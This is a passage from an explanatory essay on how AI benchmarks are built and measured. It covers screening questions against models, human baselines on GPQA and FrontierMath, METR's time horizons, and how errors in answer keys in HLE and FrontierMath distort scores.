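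The breakdown by subject supports this second explanation. o3-mini scored 18.6% to o1's 7.4% in mathematics and 15.3% to 6.9% in physics, but the two tied in computer science, and o1 was ahead in chemistry and the humanities. A penalty for having screened the questions should have lowered o1's scores in every subject, though not necessarily by the same amount. o3-mini may also share some weaknesses with OpenAI's earlier o1 models, three of which helped screen the text-only questions, and its own score may be lower as a result. HLE's table is consistent with a penalty for screening models, but establishing one would require testing the same models on the questions that screening removed.

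Benchek and colleagues acknowledge the same risk in APEX-Accounting, both for the screening models and for others from their families. They doubt that it explains the ranking, because they screened with models from three companies and the successors of two of those models did well. Claude Fable 5 came first with 56.4%, and GPT-5.6 Sol came third with 51.5%. These results show that a successor can do well despite any penalty it inherits. They are much weaker evidence about Claude Opus 4.8, which helped to screen the tasks and came fourth with 48.0%, because a modest penalty could explain the 3.5 points between it and GPT-5.6 Sol.

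### Changing the screening model

A more direct test is to screen the same questions with different models and compare the results. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) did this with 18 models on four datasets of language inference and commonsense questions. They used an algorithm called AFLite, which trains many simple classifiers on a model's internal representations of the questions, removes the questions that most of the classifiers get right, and repeats.

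Stronger screening models generally produced sets that were harder for all the tested models. On MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, most of the tested models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored more than 45%, not far above the 33% expected from guessing. Changing the screening model also changed how the tested models ranked. Phang and colleagues suggest that filtering may make a dataset unreliable for comparing models, or that it may push all the scores so close to chance that small random differences reorder them.

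The drop was especially large when the tested model and the screening model started from the same pretrained model. Phang and colleagues found signs of the same problem in Adversarial NLI, a dataset of questions that people wrote to fool a model. Filtering also favored questions on which human annotators disagreed. A question with a wrong answer key is likely to pass the filter as well, because a model that answers it correctly is marked wrong.

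These models were small by today's standards and were trained on each task before testing, so the size of the effects may not carry over to HLE. Li found milder effects in newer models. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU whose makers removed questions that most of a panel of models could answer. Half the panel consisted of descendants of Meta's Llama 2. Li compared how models ranked on the remaining MMLU questions with how they ranked on random and equally difficult sets of questions. The extra changes in ranking were mostly among models scoring near chance and among Llama 2's descendants. Li did not establish a reversal between the screening models and unrelated systems.

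*DRBENCHER* (Lee, Fernandez Astudillo and Florian, 2026) describes a system that generates questions that require identifying something from clues, looking up its properties and doing a calculation, such as finding the atmospheric pressure on a mountain the question doesn't name. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b tries each question first from memory and then with a browser and other tools, and the system drops those the model solves too often. To test whether a different screening model would choose the same questions, Lee and colleagues repeated this step with Meta's Llama 4 Maverick.

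Screening with the OpenAI model left 113 questions and screening with the Meta model left 193, with 89 in common. Lee and colleagues stress that 79% of the smaller set was also in the larger one, and call the choice of screening model a "calibration hyperparameter", a setting that makes the benchmark harder or easier. That is partly right, since the weaker model left more questions. But if only strength mattered, almost all of the smaller set would also be in the larger one. Instead, the Meta model would have removed 24 of the 113 questions that the OpenAI model couldn't answer. Luck in the attempts may explain some of these, and the rest would be questions that suit one model better than the other.

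The ARCH-B results also suggest that a large part of the difficulty is shared across models. Models that took no part in screening scored 29% on the questions no screening model had solved, 41% on those one had solved and 59% on those two had solved. Parikh and García del Castillo y López conclude that the difficulty generalises and doesn't come from weaknesses of particular models. The figures show that the difficulty generalises, but they don't rule out such weaknesses, because questions can be harder for every model and still be hardest for the models that screened them.

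How well difficulty carries over also depends on how strong the screening model is. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) describes a set of multiple-choice legal questions screened for whether a model could pick the right option without seeing the question. The researchers filtered the set until Claude Haiku 4.5, shown only the options, got 20% right. OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which was not used in the filtering, got 52% right under the same conditions, so the options still contained clues that Haiku had been unable to use.

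### Why designers screen anyway

Questions are screened against current models mainly because specialists are poor judges of what a model will find difficult. In ARCH-B, the question types that were hard for people (who were not architects) only weakly matched those that were hard for models, with a rank correlation of 0.33. Accounting experts wrote 599 realistic tasks and found that leading models could already do much of the work.

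Screening also saves expert time. HLE's organisers estimated three to five minutes per review, so reviewing each of the roughly 57,000 unsuccessful attempts once would have taken nearly 4,000 hours. Contributors also get the result immediately and can revise a question the same afternoon, while a reviewer's comments might take weeks.

The unfairness to the models used for screening also doesn't always matter. A team that wants to know whether next year's models are better than this year's needs questions that leave room for improvement, and may not care much exactly how this year's models rank. Phang and colleagues say that their findings don't rule out building test sets by screening questions against models, but ask researchers to keep the biases in mind when comparing models.

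Designers can remove the most direct bias by screening with a model they don't plan to rank. Lee and colleagues did this, as did Arnal and colleagues, who screened with Claude Haiku 4.5 and ranked six other models. Two of the six, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8, come from the same company as Haiku and may share some of its weaknesses. Fable 5 still came first, satisfying 62% of the checklist items according to human graders, while answers written by experts for a sample of 33 tasks satisfied 95%. Screening with a small model like Haiku doesn't remove questions that only stronger models find easy.

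## Measuring how hard the questions are for people

Screening can show that current models fail a question, but whether the question is expert-level depends on how hard it is for people. Models might fail a question that any attentive adult could answer, or one that specialists also get wrong because its wording is ambiguous. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to give the questions to people and record how they do, a measurement called a human baseline.

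A human baseline depends on the test conditions, just as a model's score does. Researchers must decide how closely people's training should match the questions, how long they get, whether they may search the web or run code, whether they work alone or in teams, and whether to pay them more for right answers. They also need to test people who didn't write the questions. For the accounting benchmark APEX-Accounting, Benchek and colleagues had experts write a reference answer to every task, and these answers score 100% against the marking criteria. The experts also wrote the criteria, so the 100% doesn't measure how well another accountant would do.

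### GPQA's specialists and non-specialists

David Rein and his co-authors measured how hard GPQA's questions were for people while building the benchmark. They hired 61 contractors who had or were pursuing PhDs in biology, physics or chemistry. One contractor wrote a question and explained the answer. A second, from the same field, answered it and suggested improvements. The writer revised the question, and another specialist in the field answered the new version. Three contractors from other fields then each spent at least 15 minutes trying to answer it. They could use any website but no AI assistant.

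Question writers earned bonuses when specialists got their questions right and when non-specialists got them wrong. The people answering also earned more for right answers, so they had a reason to try.

Testing both specialists and non-specialists helps explain why people fail a question. If both groups fail, the question may be badly worded or its answer key may be wrong. If both succeed, the question doesn't need much expertise, or a web search is enough to answer it. The makers of an expert-level benchmark look for questions that specialists can answer and capable outsiders can't.

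Specialists scored 65% on GPQA's extended set, and non-specialists scored 34%. Correcting for lucky guesses, as with GPT-3's MMLU score, lowers these figures to about 53% and 12%, so the non-specialists solved perhaps one question in eight without guessing. Leaving out clear mistakes that the specialists recognised afterwards raises their uncorrected score from 65% to 74%. Their remaining errors could come from faulty questions or from gaps in their knowledge, since a PhD in chemistry covers only a small part of chemistry.

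A question went into GPQA Diamond only if both specialists agreed with the answer key and at least two of the three non-specialists got it wrong. A specialist who answered wrongly could still count as agreeing after clearly describing the mistake. Requiring both specialists to agree makes the key more trustworthy, because two more people would usually have to accept a wrong answer for it to be included.

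Keeping only questions that most non-specialists got wrong also distorts the human scores on those questions. The original non-specialists scored about 22% on Diamond, below the 25% expected from guessing, but they did better than guessers would have after the same selection. If three people guessed blindly at every question, and we kept only the questions that at most one of them got right, they would score 17% on those.

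Keeping only questions that specialists have solved raises specialists' scores. Suppose every specialist has a 90% chance of solving each question in one half of a set and a 40% chance of solving each question in the other half, for an average of 65%. If we keep only the questions that two specialists both solve, most will come from the easier half, and a third specialist would score about 82% on them. The original specialists averaged about 81% on Diamond, but their own answers had helped select its questions.

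A fairer baseline requires testing new people. When OpenAI announced its o1 model in 2024, it recruited specialists with PhDs to take Diamond, and they scored 69.7%. Their score is a better comparison for GPT-6 Astra's 96.3% than the original specialists' score, although different recruits or a larger reward might have produced a different result.

### The FrontierMath competition

In 2025, Epoch AI held a competition at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to measure how well people do on FrontierMath. About forty people took part, some of them exceptional undergraduates and others with graduate training in a relevant field. They formed eight teams of four or five, and each team had 4.5 hours for 23 problems. The teams could search the web and write code, but couldn't use generative AI or ask outsiders. The best three teams won prizes of $1,000, $800 and $400, and the other participants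 received $150 each.

Epoch AI wanted to compare reasoning more than breadth of knowledge, since models already know more mathematics than any one person. So it chose seven general problems that a strong undergraduate could understand, and sixteen advanced ones in areas that suited the participants. Each advanced problem was worth twice as many points as a general one, and a team got an extra point for each area in which it solved at least one problem.

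Each team solved between three and six problems, and the average score was 19%. OpenAI's o4-mini, at its medium reasoning setting, solved five, or 22%. Together, the teams solved eight different problems, for a combined human score of 35%.

Both human figures have problems. No team had specialists in all four advanced areas, so the 19% probably understates what a well-chosen team could do. In the combined score, people had up to eight attempts at a problem, while o4-mini had one. Epoch AI concluded that human performance on these 23 problems was between these two figures, at about 20–30%.

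Epoch AI then adjusted for difficulty to estimate a baseline for the whole benchmark. The competition had a larger share of Tier 3 problems than FrontierMath, which had 300 problems at the time, so Epoch AI calculated the score for each tier and weighted the scores by each tier's share of the full benchmark.

| Tier | Competition problems | Share of competition | Share of full benchmark | Weight of one problem after adjustment |
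|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 17% | 20% | 5 points |
| 2 | 3 | 13% | 40% | 13 points |
| 3 | 16 | 70% | 40% | 2.5 points |

The adjustment raised the average team's score from 19% to about 30% and the combined score from 35% to 52%. These two results give Epoch AI's estimated range of 30–50%. The estimate depends heavily on the three Tier 2 problems, which together carry 40% of the weight. Solving one more of them would raise a team's score by 13 percentage points.

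Epoch AI also tried the adjustment on o4-mini, whose score on the full benchmark it already knew. The method predicted 37%, but the actual score was 19%. The easier competition problems may have been unusually easy for their tiers. If they were easier for people to the same degree, the human range would fall from 30–52% to about 15–27%. Epoch AI doubted the adjustment for this reason, but still thought 30–50% was the most informative range.

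The range also assumes that the time limit didn't matter much. Each team had about 20 person-hours, or a little under an hour per problem, whereas FrontierMath's creators say a typical problem takes an expert hours or days. Participants who answered a survey had spent an average of 40 minutes on their favorite problem. With a week for each problem, the same people might have done far better. Because Epoch AI matched the problems to the participants, the estimate describes mathematicians working in areas they know. The same team would probably do worse on a random selection from FrontierMath.

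Every team failed fifteen of the competition's problems, and some of these may have contained errors that Epoch AI has since corrected.

### Why HLE has no human score

HLE's organisers published no human baseline, and it isn't obvious what such a baseline would measure. One person would know a few of its hundred or so subjects and get almost everything else wrong, so a score of 3%, for example, would mainly reflect the fact that people specialise.

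Even a panel with a specialist for each subject may be unable to answer some questions, because a subject is often too broad for one person to know all of it. A scholar of ancient languages may not read Palmyrene, and an ornithologist may never have studied the tendons in a hummingbird's tail. For some questions, the contributor may be one of the few people who could answer from memory. The panel's score would depend on how narrowly the researchers matched specialists to questions, and on whether the specialists were allowed to look things up.

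Measuring how hard HLE's questions are for people would be feasible, though finding the right specialists would be harder than paying them. With two specialists per question, each spending half an hour, the 2,500 public questions would take 2,500 hours. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, used 2,529 hours of human attempts to measure the difficulty of about 170 tasks.

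HLE's reviewers don't provide a human baseline either. They usually spend a few minutes reading the question together with the contributor's answer and explanation, and checking an answer is easier than finding one. Specialists who later re-examined HLE disagreed with some of its answers, but they were also checking answers, not taking a test. So when someone writes that a model has passed human level on HLE, there is no measured human level to compare it with.

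Even a good panel would have an advantage over the models, because contributors removed questions that models could answer but not those that people could. People are therefore in the same position as a model that wasn't used in screening. Kwa and colleagues make this objection to adversarially filtered benchmarks in general and give HLE as an example.

### Human time as a measure of difficulty

Percentage scores are hard to compare between benchmarks because they depend on which questions each one contains. Kwa, West and their co-authors, mostly from the AI-testing nonprofit METR, proposed measuring a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person. Picking out a shell script from four file names takes about 3 seconds, fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes 9 minutes, and speeding up a tool for testing trading strategies by a factor of 30 takes 8 hours.

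They then had models attempt the same tasks and fitted a curve for each model:

log-odds of success = β(log₂ h − log₂ t)

Here t is the human time for the task, β is how quickly success declines as tasks get longer, and h is the model's 50% time horizon. When t equals h, the log-odds are zero and the model succeeds half the time. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives an average β of about 0.6 for these tasks. A model with a two-hour horizon would then succeed on about 65% of one-hour tasks, 35% of four-hour tasks and 14% of sixteen-hour tasks. The horizon measures how difficult a task the model can do, not how long the model works, and models usually finish much faster than people.

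The human times depend on who does the work. METR hires skilled programmers who are new to each task. In one test on five real issues from METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers. One fix took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81 minutes. The models' success rates were consistent with the contractors' times but worse than the maintainers' times would predict. A two-hour horizon is therefore closer to two hours of a new freelancer's work than two hours of an experienced employee's.

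METR calculates a task's time as the geometric mean of the successful attempts and ignores the failed ones, which makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. If two of five people finish a task in an hour each and the other three work all afternoon without solving it, the task's time is still one hour. Kwa and colleagues ignored failures because many people failed for reasons that don't apply to models. Their payment scheme rewarded success and speed, so a contractor who was stuck could earn more by making a quick guess and moving to another task. Kwa and colleagues calculated a time horizon of only about 1.5 hours for the contractors themselves, although METR would pay for up to eight hours on a task.

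### When tasks take too long to time

These problems grow with the length of the task. People succeed less than half the time on many of the longer ones, so getting three successful attempts at a 40-hour task could easily require six people and 240 hours. METR often estimates the time instead. In the original study, researchers estimated the times for 21 of 169 tasks, which had no human baseline. A separate group of tasks, in machine learning, had a time of exactly eight hours because METR gave people that long to get the best result they could.

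METR later enlarged the collection to 228 tasks. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report that 29% of these tasks use an expert's time estimate because METR had no valid measured time. METR (2026) acknowledges in a note on the method's limitations that most of the longer tasks lack baselines.

As models improve, more of the result depends on those tasks. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that in February 2026 METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The collection had only 19 software tasks with estimated times above eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once. In May, when METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

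In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with uncertain human times. The time it takes for horizons to double changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons themselves were more sensitive. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28–47%, and a consistent error as large as the usual difference between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Such an error has little effect on the doubling time because it applies equally to every task, which shifts the whole trend up or down without changing its slope. An error only in the long tasks would change the slope, because it would affect recent models but not older ones. For instance, if METR's guesses for long tasks were twice the true times, recent progress would look faster than it was.

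METR updated its measurements in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original collection. The strongest models can still fail these tasks, but adding them makes the models' time horizons depend even more on estimates of how long tasks take people.

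The update also includes open-ended tasks where quality matters more than time. Models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. For tasks like these, researchers can compare a model's work with human judgment without knowing how many hours a person would take.

Cotra also doubts that the hours one person would need remain a good measure of difficulty for tasks this long. A school test with a hundred questions may take a child an hour, but it is a hundred separate tasks of about thirty seconds each. Many software projects that take months may also be collections of shorter tasks that several people could do at once. One of Cotra's colleagues at METR therefore suggested measuring how long a large team would need. A project that a team could finish in a week would then count as a one-week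 task, even if it would take one person a year.

Time is also a poor measure of difficulty for questions that test rare knowledge. A specialist might answer the hummingbird question in ten seconds, while most other people would never get it without looking it up.

### Do people and models find the same questions hard?

Kwa and colleagues found that the time people needed for METR's original tasks accounted for about 83% of the variation in models' average success rates. But those tasks ranged from one second to many hours, and almost any sensible measure of difficulty would rate building a piece of software as harder than choosing a file.

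The relationship between human time and difficulty is weaker over a smaller range. Nguyen and Fithian analysed 26 models, letting the data determine the shape of this relationship, and found that difficulty hardly rises as human time increases from 2 to 30 minutes. A model that improves from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon has therefore made a much smaller advance than one that improves from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both horizons have grown tenfold.

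Tasks that take people the same amount of time can also differ greatly in difficulty for a model. METR reports that, among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 solved about a third every time, never solved another third, and had mixed results across runs on the rest. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues that METR's curve doesn't account for such differences and therefore overstates the length of task that models can do with 80% reliability by about a factor of ten.

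For GPQA Diamond, METR compared models' results with the times the specialists had recorded for each question. GPT-4 Turbo did noticeably worse on questions that took the specialists longer. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much stronger model, did almost as well on the long questions as on the short ones. METR suggests that errors in the answer key may be part of the reason. When a model can solve nearly everything, questions with wrong answers in the key make up a larger share of its failures, and these questions can be short as well as long.

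Other proxies for difficulty predicted models' success less well. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, the price a client had paid didn't predict whether OpenAI's o1 would succeed. Models did only slightly worse on questions about longer videos, probably because a question about an hour-long video may still depend on just a few moments.

The FrontierMath competition gives a small example of models succeeding on the same problems as people. All five problems that o4-mini solved were among the eight that at least one human team solved. If the model's successes were unrelated to the people's, an overlap this complete would happen about once in 600 times. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro solved the same five.

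Difficulty for people matched difficulty for models much less closely on ARCH-B's questions about images of buildings. One likely reason is that these questions depend on vision. METR found in 2025 that models' time horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software and reasoning tasks. A model may be able to write code that would take a person an hour, yet fail to click the right button, which takes a person only a few seconds.

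## Finding errors in the answer key

People and models can both fail a question because its answer key is wrong, and the harder a question is, the fewer people can check the key.

### Why hard questions collect wrong keys

Phan and colleagues told HLE's reviewers that they need not verify a contributor's full solution if that would take more than five minutes. In five minutes, a reviewer can judge whether a question is clear and its explanation plausible, but often can't tell whether the answer is right. Full checks were impractical because spending even one hour on each of the roughly 13,000 questions that reached human review would have taken a full-time reviewer more than six years.

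Wrongly keyed questions also tend to survive screening, since a model gets no credit for solving one, so screening increases their share.

Suppose that 5% of submitted questions have wrong keys. Nearly all of these survive, because a model can match a wrong key only by making the same mistake or by luck. Suppose also that the models fail 15% of the sound questions. Out of 2,000 submissions, 100 wrongly keyed questions and 285 sound ones go forward, so 26% of the survivors have wrong keys. In general, if w is the share of submissions with wrong keys and q is the share of sound questions that the models fail, then

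share of survivors with wrong keys ≈ w / (w + (1 − w)q)

| Sound questions the models fail | Survivors with wrong keys, if 5% of submissions have them |
|---|---|
| 50% | 10% |
| 15% | 26% |
| 5% | 51% |
| 2% | 72% |

Stronger screening models solve, and so remove, more of the sound questions but can't remove the wrongly keyed ones, so errors make up more of what remains. The 5% and 15% are only illustrative, but together they let through 19% of submissions, close to HLE's 13,000 questions from 70,000 attempts. To bring the share of wrong keys from 26% back down to 5%, reviewers would have to catch 85 of the 100 wrongly keyed questions without rejecting any sound ones.

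Screening also gives contributors misleading feedback. A contributor whose answer key is wrong sees every model fail, which is the result contributors hope for, and so has little reason to recheck the solution. If the key is correct but the question is easy, the contributor learns at once that the models can solve it and has to rewrite it. Ríos (2025), in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*, also traces HLE's errors to its rule for selecting questions.

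### HLE's audits and the dispute with FutureHouse

HLE's organisers audited two samples of 300 questions each. They recruited students from leading American universities to solve the questions in full. When a student disagreed with the answer key, the student discussed the question with its author and the organisers until they reached a consensus. From the first sample, the organisers learned which kinds of question were often faulty, such as those that relied on rounded numbers, and they removed or revised similar questions before drawing the second.

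Phan and colleagues estimated the final rate of expert disagreement at 15.4%, which would be about 385 of the 2,500 public questions. With a sample of 300, the margin of error is about four percentage points. They also ran a bug bounty that let the public report errors.

In July 2025, FutureHouse, a nonprofit that builds AI systems for scientific research, published a much higher error estimate for part of the benchmark. Its researchers checked the answers to HLE's 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions with the help of Crow, an AI agent that searches scientific papers, and independent specialists. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, they found that about 29% of the answers conflicted with published research. Ríos adds that the literature supported about half of the answers and the remaining 20% or so depended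 on how one interpreted the question.

HLE's organisers then had several specialists review each question in a set covering biology, chemistry and health. The disagreement rate was about 18%. It rose to 25%, close to FutureHouse's figure, if one dissenting reviewer was enough to count against a question. In some cases, one reviewer could confirm the answer from a decades-old paper or a basic concept that the others had missed.

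This is a good reason not to trust a single reviewer, and it explains much of the gap between the two groups, though 18% is still nearly one question in five.

Phan and colleagues also argued that some questions draw on contributors' own laboratory experience, which a literature search may not turn up. If so, the answers to those questions are harder to defend as well as harder to refute. When only the contributor can confirm an answer, a model that instead gives the one best supported by the literature is marked wrong, and outsiders can't tell whether that is correct. Their other argument was that some multiple-choice questions require only the most plausible of the listed options, while outside reviewers had looked for sources that would establish an answer on its own. An answer could meet the first standard and fail the second, so the two groups could agree on the evidence and still report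 different error rates.

### How errors change a score

If a share e of the questions are unsound, because of a wrong key or faulty wording, and a model gets no credit for them, then

observed score ≈ (1 − e) × true score

Here the true score is what the model would get if every unsound question were fixed. A perfect test-taker has a true score of 100%, so the ceiling is 1 − e.

The table applies this to an early estimate of FrontierMath's error rate, 5%, and to the share of its problems in which Epoch AI eventually found errors, 42%. It also shows how many of a model's apparent failures are questions it actually solved, assuming it can solve unsound questions, once fixed, as often as sound ones.

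| True score | Observed score at e = 5% | Failures that are really solved | Observed score at e = 42% | Failures that are really solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4% | 3.2% | 0.2% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| 50% | 47.5% | 5% | 29% | 30% |
| 95% | 90% | 49% | 55% | 89% |
| 100% | 95% | 100% | 58% | 100% |

Under these assumptions, even if 42% of FrontierMath's problems had errors, the score of about 2% that models got at its release would correspond to a true score of at most 3.4%, so errors can't explain why the models did so badly. Errors matter much more when scores are high. A model with a true score of 95% fails one sound problem in twenty, so nearly nine tenths of its apparent failures come from unsound problems at e = 42%, and about half do at e = 5%. Errors also shrink the differences between models. At e = 42%, models with true scores of 90% and 100% would score 52% and 58%.

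The 3.4% could be too low for a benchmark that used screening, because wrongly keyed questions survive screening even when they are easy. In the example with 2,000 submissions, 85% of the sound questions could be solved by at least one screening model. The same is presumably true of about 85 of the 100 wrongly keyed questions, if somebody fixed the keys. Those 85 make up 22% of the questions that survived. HLE's release scores may therefore have understated what models could do by more than the simple formula gives. Rerunning GPT-4o and o1 on repaired HLE questions would be a good way to check.

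### What happened when researchers repaired HLE

In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked all 2,500 public questions. The researchers work at the Chinese technology company Alibaba, some on the team that makes its Qwen models. Outside specialists judged the wording, answer and explanation of each question separately, and several leading models attempted each question eight times. Internal experts then weighed this evidence and accepted 668 questions without changes. For questions that looked faulty but fixable, two independent teams proposed repairs, and the internal experts chose or combined them. This produced another 1,143 usable questions. The remaining 689 are uncertain.

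Not all of the 73% of questions outside the first group had wrong keys. Many repairs changed only the explanation, which has no effect on a model's score. The auditors often marked a question "uncertain" because they lacked the expertise or evidence to decide. Among the questions that failed the first check, they couldn't settle roughly two thirds to three quarters of the answers in physics, engineering and the humanities. They could usually settle the answers in mathematics and biology, and they judged 37–38% of those answers to be wrong.

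The change in scores gives a rough estimate of how many errors mattered. GPT-5.2 gained 38 points on the questions whose wording or answer had changed, and 10 points on the text-only benchmark as a whole. If it gained nothing on the other questions, the changed ones must make up about 26% of the benchmark. Most other models' scores lead to about the same estimate, which doesn't count any errors that remain among the uncertain questions.

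One of the repaired questions concerns speculative decoding, a way of speeding up a language model. A draft model proposes each piece of text, and a target model accepts it with probability min(1, P_target/P_draft), where P_target and P_draft are the probabilities the two models assign to that piece. The question asked for the acceptance rate when the same model plays both roles. The original answer was below 1, because graphics chips may compute the two probabilities slightly differently. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 1, since the probabilities are equal in theory. Under the original key, a model that gave this textbook answer was marked wrong, though a contributor could reply that the question was about real hardware.

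The next table shows how five models did on text-only questions before and after the repairs. The last column is calculated on the assumption that the changed questions are 26% of the total.

| Model | All questions, before | All questions, after | Changed questions, before | Changed questions, after | Unchanged questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40% | 48% | 19% | 49% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39% | 47% | 20% | 50% | 46% |
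| GPT-5.2 | 33% | 43% | 14% | 52% | 40% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30% | 39% | 14% | 48% | 36% |
| Grok 4.1 | 20% | 29% | 8% | 43% | 24% |

The models scored 8–20% on the changed questions even before the repairs. The formula treats these scores as zero, so it slightly overstates the damage. Some repairs only fixed notation that a model could read past, and a model may sometimes have repeated the key's mistake. A fuller version of the formula is

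observed score = (1 − e)s + er

where s is the model's score on sound questions and r is its score on unsound ones. For GPT-5.2, the second term contributes nearly 4 of its 33 points.

All five models did better on the repaired questions than on the unchanged ones, and the difference was largest for the weaker models. Grok 4.1 was 24 points behind Gemini 3 Pro on the unchanged questions but only 6 points behind on the repaired ones. We would expect this if many of the repaired questions were never very hard and had survived screening because their answer keys were wrong.

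There are two other possible explanations. First, the unchanged questions include the uncertain ones, and any wrong keys among those would lower the models' scores. Second, Zhai and colleagues used models' answers as evidence when they checked and repaired questions, so the new keys may favour answers models tend to give. The internal experts had the final decision, but they knew what the models had answered. The new keys would be more convincing if specialists who hadn't seen any model's answer solved a sample of the repaired questions and reached the same answers.

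Wrong keys also distort measurements of a model's calibration. On the changed questions, GPT-5.2's calibration error fell from 63 to 28 after the repairs. Some of its apparent overconfidence had come from being sure of answers that were originally marked wrong but that the auditors considered correct.

### The FrontierMath audit

Mathematicians peer-reviewed FrontierMath's problems for correctness and ambiguity. Epoch AI then commissioned second reviews of a random sample and found that about one problem in twenty needed correction. The reference site systems-analysis.ru describes a second review of 35 problems that found two wrong answers and six missing assumptions. If this is the same review, the one-in-twenty figure counts only the wrong answers. With two wrong answers, a sample of 35 is also too small to rule out a true error rate of nearly 20%. Counting the missing assumptions as errors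 would raise the sample's error rate to as much as 23%.

Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* later estimated how much of the benchmark the models of the time could solve. Models had solved 57% of the problems at least once. Epoch AI knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of the problems but allowed for 10% to be safe, and it concluded that another 20% were probably too hard for those models.

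Individual errors kept turning up. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists corrections from January 2026 to two Tier 4 problems. In one, the grading program had marked correct answers from GPT-5 Pro and four versions of GPT-5.2 as wrong. In the other, the problem statement contained an error. Epoch AI reran the better models on the corrected problem, and only two versions of GPT-5.2 solved it. The statement of a public sample problem was also wrong. Several models had correctly answered the problem as written, giving 281718171540, but received no credit.

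On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of all FrontierMath problems, and that it believed most of the flags were valid. Human reviewers then went through the problems, and Epoch AI published the outcome on 12 June. According to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), Epoch AI corrected 123 problems and removed five in Tiers 1 to 3, and corrected twelve and removed seven in Tier 4. In total, it corrected or removed 147 of the original 350 problems, or 42%.

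Errors appeared in 43% of the problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and 38% of those in Tier 4, so research-level problems were no more likely to contain errors than easier ones. The seven problems removed from Tier 4 were a much larger share of their tier than the five removed from Tiers 1 to 3, perhaps because research-level problems are harder to repair.

Many of the problems that looked too hard for models in the earlier analysis probably contained errors. If every error in Tiers 1 to 3 had made its problem impossible to get right, only about 57% of the problems would have been solvable, and models had already solved 57%. The match may be a coincidence, since some errors probably didn't prevent an answer from being marked correct.

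### Did the corrections double GPT-5.5's score?

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the faults as "small but critical errors" and reports that scores rose across the board while the ranking of models stayed similar. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), an article by a consultancy, lists OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at about 35% on the original Tier 4 and 72.5% on the corrected version, and attributes most of the rise to the corrections.

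Epoch AI tests models on the problems it keeps private. Tier 4 had 48 of these before the audit and 41 after it. GPT-5.5's score rose from 35.4%, or 17 of 48, to 72.5%, or 29 of 40 (Epoch AI's rules allow a run to count when a problem fails to complete for technical reasons). The model therefore got twelve more problems right, which is also the number of Tier 4 problems Epoch AI had corrected.

The corrections could account for the whole rise only if GPT-5.5 had failed all twelve corrected problems before, solved all twelve afterwards, and again solved every problem it had solved earlier, which isn't very likely. If the errors meant it received no credit on the 19 corrected or removed problems, its 17 right answers came from the other 29, a success rate of 59%. At that rate it would solve about seven of the twelve corrected problems, and its new score would also be about 59%.

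The same calculation is possible for three other systems:

| System | Original Tier 4 | Expected after corrections | Corrected Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro | 13% | 21% | 20% |
| GPT-5.5 | 35% | 59% | 73% |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 40% | 66% | 78% |
| Google's AI co-mathematician | 48% | 79% | 76% |

GPT-5 Pro's original score is from Epoch AI's first test, in which the model solved six of the 48 problems. Counting the answer that Epoch AI accepted in January would raise the model's expected score to 24%. The LLM Reference site, which republishes Epoch AI's results, lists GPT-5 Pro's new score and GPT-5.5 Pro's original one. The other figures come from Digital Applied.

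The corrections seem to explain most, but not all, of the increase in these scores. GPT-5.5 Pro originally solved 19 problems and later solved 32. Solving all twelve corrected problems would have raised its total only to 31, so at least one new success was on a problem that Epoch AI hadn't changed.

Random variation between runs may explain the rest, since a single problem is worth more than two points and GPT-5.5's new score has a standard error of about seven points. The test conditions may also have differed. Epoch AI's instructions set the same limit of a million tokens (the units of text that models read and write) for both versions, but companies also run FrontierMath themselves. Epoch AI has warned that OpenAI's results can differ from Epoch's because OpenAI may use more computing power, different software around the model or a different set of problems. Digital Applied notes that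 Google's system had no such compute limit when it scored 48%.

Later results suggest that Tier 4's answer keys now contain few errors, if any. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored 100% on the private problems in a test by Epoch AI. The answers are almost impossible to guess, so if several keys were wrong, a model would be very unlikely to match them all unless it made the same mistakes as whoever wrote or corrected them. Shared mistakes are slightly more plausible than they sound, because AI systems helped with the review.

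### Errors in the marking

A model can also lose points when the key is right, because the AI model grading the response may mark a correct answer wrong if its form differs from the key's.

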